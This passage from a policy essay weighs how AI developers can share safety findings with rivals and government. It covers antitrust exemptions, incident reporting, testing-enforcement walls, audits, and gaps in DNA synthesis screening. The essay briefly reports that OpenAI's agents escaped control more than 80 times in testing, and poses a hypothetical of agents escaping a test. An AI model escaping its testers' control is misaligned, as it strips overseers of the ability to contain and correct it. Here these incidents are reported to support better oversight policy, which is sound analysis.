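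Universal coverage would also ease a problem with secrecy. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that policies should not let a criminal easily identify which suppliers might let an order through. Yet HHS has to publish its list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where they can buy. A supplier may be missing from the list only because it doesn't serve federally funded laboratories, but a criminal can still use it to rule out the approved suppliers. If every supplier had to screen orders, publishing the list would reveal much less.

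The policy puts NIST, whose unit CAISI tests AI models, in charge of checking DNA-screening software. If CAISI found that a new model could design sequences that escaped detection, its colleagues at NIST could turn the finding into a restricted test for every approved screener. It is uncertain whether NIST can afford this, because its new duties depend on available funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time.

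Wang also reports criticism from two other biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about orders below the 50-letter limit, and about customers who split purchases among suppliers that can't see one another's records. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to newly sold machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, but owners of the many older machines still in use don't have to trade them in. Scientists can also alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Gronvall supports screening but would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether an epidemic began in a laboratory or in nature.

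## How can protected dialogue be combined with binding duties?

Microsoft's researchers could discuss the gap in DNA screening for 10 months because nobody involved had much to fear from the conversation. A frontier developer that finds a danger in its own model has more to worry about, and legal protection might persuade it to disclose the danger. The public also has reason to want a law that requires disclosure whether or not the developer is willing. Legislators could provide both the protection and the duty, but only if they are careful about what they protect.

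### What keeps a company quiet

Antitrust law discourages developers from talking to one another. Competitors may break it if they agree on what to sell or when, and a conversation about a jailbreak could turn to release dates. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that cautious companies may avoid cooperating merely because they suspect enforcers would object.

Liability can discourage companies from telling officials about a danger, because a report to CAISI is also a dated record that the company knew about it. A victim's lawyer could use that record against the company. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written just after three labs had promised Britain early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone warn that labs might even stop running the tests that reveal risks. They suggest that officials give assurances about how they will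 use what they learn, perhaps including protection from liability.

Companies also worry about losing control of their documents. Anyone can request records from American agencies, and a developer can't be sure an official or judge will consider a particular test result exempt from disclosure. A trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner is careless with it. Mulani and Whittlestone would let only a few trusted officials read the full reports and decide beforehand who else could see what.

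Finally, a company may fear that a tester will pass its findings to an enforcer. Developers had more reason for this fear by the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation of several AI companies for possible deception and harm to consumers. The commission's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has told developers to report incidents. Lina Khan, a former chair, said her successor had made clear that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. If so, a developer that shares information with the task force is in effect sharing it with the agency that investigates developers.

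No single protection covers all of these risks. An antitrust exemption wouldn't stop a victim from suing, and a tester's promise of confidentiality wouldn't stop an antitrust claim.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum dealt with some of these fears by limiting their March 2025 agreement to threats, flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to act on its own. A company that receives a warning may use it to test its models, strengthen its safeguards or prepare for an incident, but not to improve its product in other ways. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law.

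The agreement covers only Forum members, which excludes governments, xAI and every start-up, though the Forum hopes to admit more companies. It is also voluntary, so the public has no assurance that a member will pass on an embarrassing finding.

Even the Forum's members avoid some subjects. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, about distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Meserole said antitrust worries had made members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about stopping it. He thought distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6.

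Distillation is the clearest example of antitrust fears stopping companies from discussing a security problem. The companies also have money at stake, because a cheap copy of a model takes customers as well as spreading dangerous skills. An exemption that helped them fight distillation wouldn't necessarily make them more candid about their own models' faults.

### Sharing a warning, or agreeing to wait

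Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC whether a planned collaboration is legal, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, offered companies little reassurance in April 2026 when he told a conference that he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

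Cybersecurity offers a precedent for protected dialogue. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Their statement couldn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the following year.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed something similar for AI on 23 July 2026, when they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, emphasises distillation by foreign adversaries, but the bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, loss of human control over a model, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies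 could exchange information and assistance about these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing or release without waiting for permission, as long as they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk worried them and what they planned to restrict.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls to keep it from using what it learned for other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a judge to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

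The U.S. Senate bill has two weaknesses in how it handles notices of a planned delay. The public could not obtain them, so people might never learn that the leading developers had all stopped because they found something alarming. The Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Read literally, this limit would stop its lawyers from alerting CAISI, which could otherwise test other companies' models for the same danger. The sponsors could fix both problems by requiring a short public notice and letting the department pass the details to testers.

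Just Security published the fullest case for the bill, by writers whose institute had advised its sponsors. They argue that antitrust law might even stop developers from agreeing to give the government more than 30 days with a new model. Each developer might be willing to wait longer if its rivals did, but agreeing to wait could look like a plan to restrict supply.

The politics became harder in September, when Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both an exemption and new regulations, because the two together could protect them from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern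 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration took a similar view. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, before later negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Others think that companies already have enough room to coordinate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned against letting officials weigh lost competition against safety, citing a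 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

The experts were answering a question about slowing down, which is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend. A warning about a jailbreak restricts nobody's sales, and official guidance might be enough to let engineers send it the same day. An agreement to delay keeps products off the market, so the companies would need either an exemption or a public authority to impose the delay on all of them. Having a public authority impose it seems safer, because the companies would not be choosing how much competition to give up.

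### What each design requires and protects

Antitrust reform would mainly help companies talk to each other. Several other proposals deal with what companies tell the government, and most of them combine a duty with some protection.

| Design | What the company must do | What it protects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and users | Report serious incidents; users may report voluntarily | Users who come forward, if legislators provide for it | The agency that receives both sets of reports |
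| Responsible reporting | Send safety-critical information to officials, and suitable parts to other developers and outside experts | Sensitive commercial and technical details | Officials and outside experts |
| Safe harbour for prompt disclosure | Report a fault quickly and repair it | The company, from some penalties | An agency or a court |
| Wall between testers and enforcers | Give testers access, if a law adds that duty | Test findings, from use in punishing the company | A court or an inspector general |
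| Long private report and short public one | File the first and publish the second | Details that would help attackers or competitors | An auditor who reads both |
| Research centres as assessors | Nothing beyond the present voluntary framework | Classified tests | The centres, although agencies make the final decision |

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy favours the first design because developers can examine their internal records, while users may be the first to notice harm after release. Comparing the two sets of reports could also help estimate how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, users report 30, and 10 appear in both sets. Users have then reported a quarter of the incidents that developers reported. If users report a quarter of all incidents, their 30 reports imply a total of about 120, half of which appear in neither set. Biologists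 use a similar method to estimate fish populations. The estimate would be too low if both groups mostly noticed the same conspicuous accidents, and it would miss incidents inside a laboratory, which users never see.

Senator Mark Warner would place the duty on testing instead of incident reporting. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes his Secure AI Development Act as creating a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. That might catch more dangers before release, but a company would still be free to hide an embarrassing accident afterwards.

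Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed the second design in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), which combines voluntary arrangements with regulation. Its main attraction is that several people who could act on a finding can learn of it without all of them seeing every detail. For example, an official might need the full test, while a rival developer needs only enough to check its own model.

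Mulani and Whittlestone describe what a long private report could contain. Developers would report their tests, the results and the computing power behind a model, ideally at least a month before training and again a month before release, with updates in between. This has advantages over simply handing over the finished model, because officials would learn about tests they can't run themselves and hear of a worrying trend while the company could still easily change course. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot, but a legislature could make the reports compulsory and have developers publish a short version. An auditor would then confirm that the short version omitted only what the developer was entitled to withhold.

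To keep testing separate from enforcement, the law has to distinguish between what a developer tells testers and the underlying facts. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its agents escaped from a test. The law could bar prosecutors from using that message but still let them subpoena the test logs. Without that distinction, a company could protect any damaging record by sending a copy to CAISI.

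In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an outside check on the NSA's benchmarks. The Defense Department would choose which federally funded research centres could assess the standards behind them. Candidates include MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud computing services. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

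### Three hard cases

A sensible arrangement has to work even when a company or government behaves badly. The hardest cases are a company that refuses to take part, one that shares everything but releases its model anyway, and a government that uses what it learns for the wrong purpose.

| Design | The company won't join | It shares but won't delay | The government misuses what it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
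| Reports from developers and users | The duty still applies, and users can report | Nobody can order a delay | Little protection |
| Responsible reporting | Works only where the law requires reports | Experts and rivals can object | More people know what officials were told |
| Safe harbour | May attract a company that expects to be caught | Protection can depend on fixing the danger | Covers some penalties, but perhaps not export controls |
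| Wall between testers and enforcers | Removes one reason to refuse | Could hinder action without an emergency exception | The best protection, if a court enforces it |
| Long and short reports | The duty still applies | The public may learn that the danger remains | Outsiders have something to compare with officials' actions |
| Research centres | No effect | No effect | May expose a bad standard, but can't overrule a decision |

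The most direct way to deal with a company that refuses to join a dialogue is to impose a duty on everyone. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do this. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, large developers would have to write, follow and publish a framework that met minimum requirements, and undergo an annual audit. Cybersecurity Dive reports that licensed auditors would get access to company materials and report to CAISI. Officials would therefore learn something even about companies that refuse to talk to them.

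This still wouldn't reach a foreign developer that ignored American law, or a small one below the bill's thresholds. But if such a company publishes its model for anyone to download, CAISI can test the model without the company's permission and warn others. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A company that discloses a danger but won't delay is harder to deal with, because it may be acting rationally. Suppose a month's delay would cost it $100 million if its rivals carried on but only $20 million if they waited too, and it values the extra safety at $50 million. It will wait only if the others do. A Lawfare article on whether labs may agree to pause quotes researchers who call this a collective action problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise treats the race between labs as a threat to responsible development. An antitrust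 exemption could let willing companies wait together, but it would not bind a company that still refused.

Somebody therefore needs the power to order a delay. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even inside the company that built it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. OpenAI's blueprint includes no such power and would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in a markup of the proposal that this would make the requirement only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

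Anthropic drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or of outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from allowing the model's release.

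Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. But the one-sided instruction is hard to defend, and a full court case may be too slow for a model that a company plans to release next week. A short emergency order followed by quick court review, much as Conner proposed, would deal with both problems better, because the government could act before the release and the company could soon make officials explain themselves.

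The same arrangement would help against a government that misuses what it learns. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic feared the government's power over it more than a government too weak to restrain everyone. That may be unfair to Anthropic, but fear of the government's power is reasonable, because an official could use a confidential test to punish a critic, help a favoured competitor or gain an advantage in a contract dispute.

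Research centres would offer only partial protection. They are independent of developers, but the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, would choose them. A published standard and a wall that courts can enforce would protect a company better, because the company could show a judge what officials had promised and how they had broken those promises. The wall would need an exception for imminent danger, since a tester who finds that a model is about to cause a disaster must be able to tell someone with the power to stop it. The law could require officials who used the exception to record their reasons and send them to a court or a congressional committee.

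### Excuses, silence and friendly regulators

Safe harbours can excuse negligence. A developer might run careless tests, promptly report the resulting accident and expect no penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting only companies that audit themselves systematically, which would reduce this risk. Legislators could also waive the government's fine while preserving victims' right to compensation. The company would then have less reason to hide the accident but would still pay for the damage.

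Mulani and Whittlestone warn that mandatory or duplicate requests may reduce the amount and quality of the information companies share, and they propose that developers report to a single body. The Frontier Model Forum adds that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause of a problem. Both concerns are plausible, but neither source measures the effect.

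A law could require less detail at first. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and if every such event required a full investigation and a formal report, staff might classify fewer of them as a loss of control. The law could instead require staff to log each event briefly, notify officials quickly of the serious cases and explain the causes later. Voluntary conversations could continue alongside these duties. The definitions would still take work, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted when it compared OpenAI's proposal with the 2022 cyber incident law, which had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

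The close contact that makes joint testing useful also increases the risk of regulatory capture. Testers who meet a developer's engineers every week may come to share their assumptions, and an agency that will need access again may be reluctant to embarrass the company. Paying private auditors doesn't solve this by itself. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

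The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, which would set a minimum standard but still let developers choose who examines them. An agency could instead assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. Mulani and Whittlestone would also consult academics and outside organisations on the policy recommendations that result from confidential sharing. These outsiders would be more useful if they knew how many serious findings testers had made, how many the developers had fixed, and how long the rest had gone unfixed. An agency could publish those numbers every quarter without revealing any jailbreaks.
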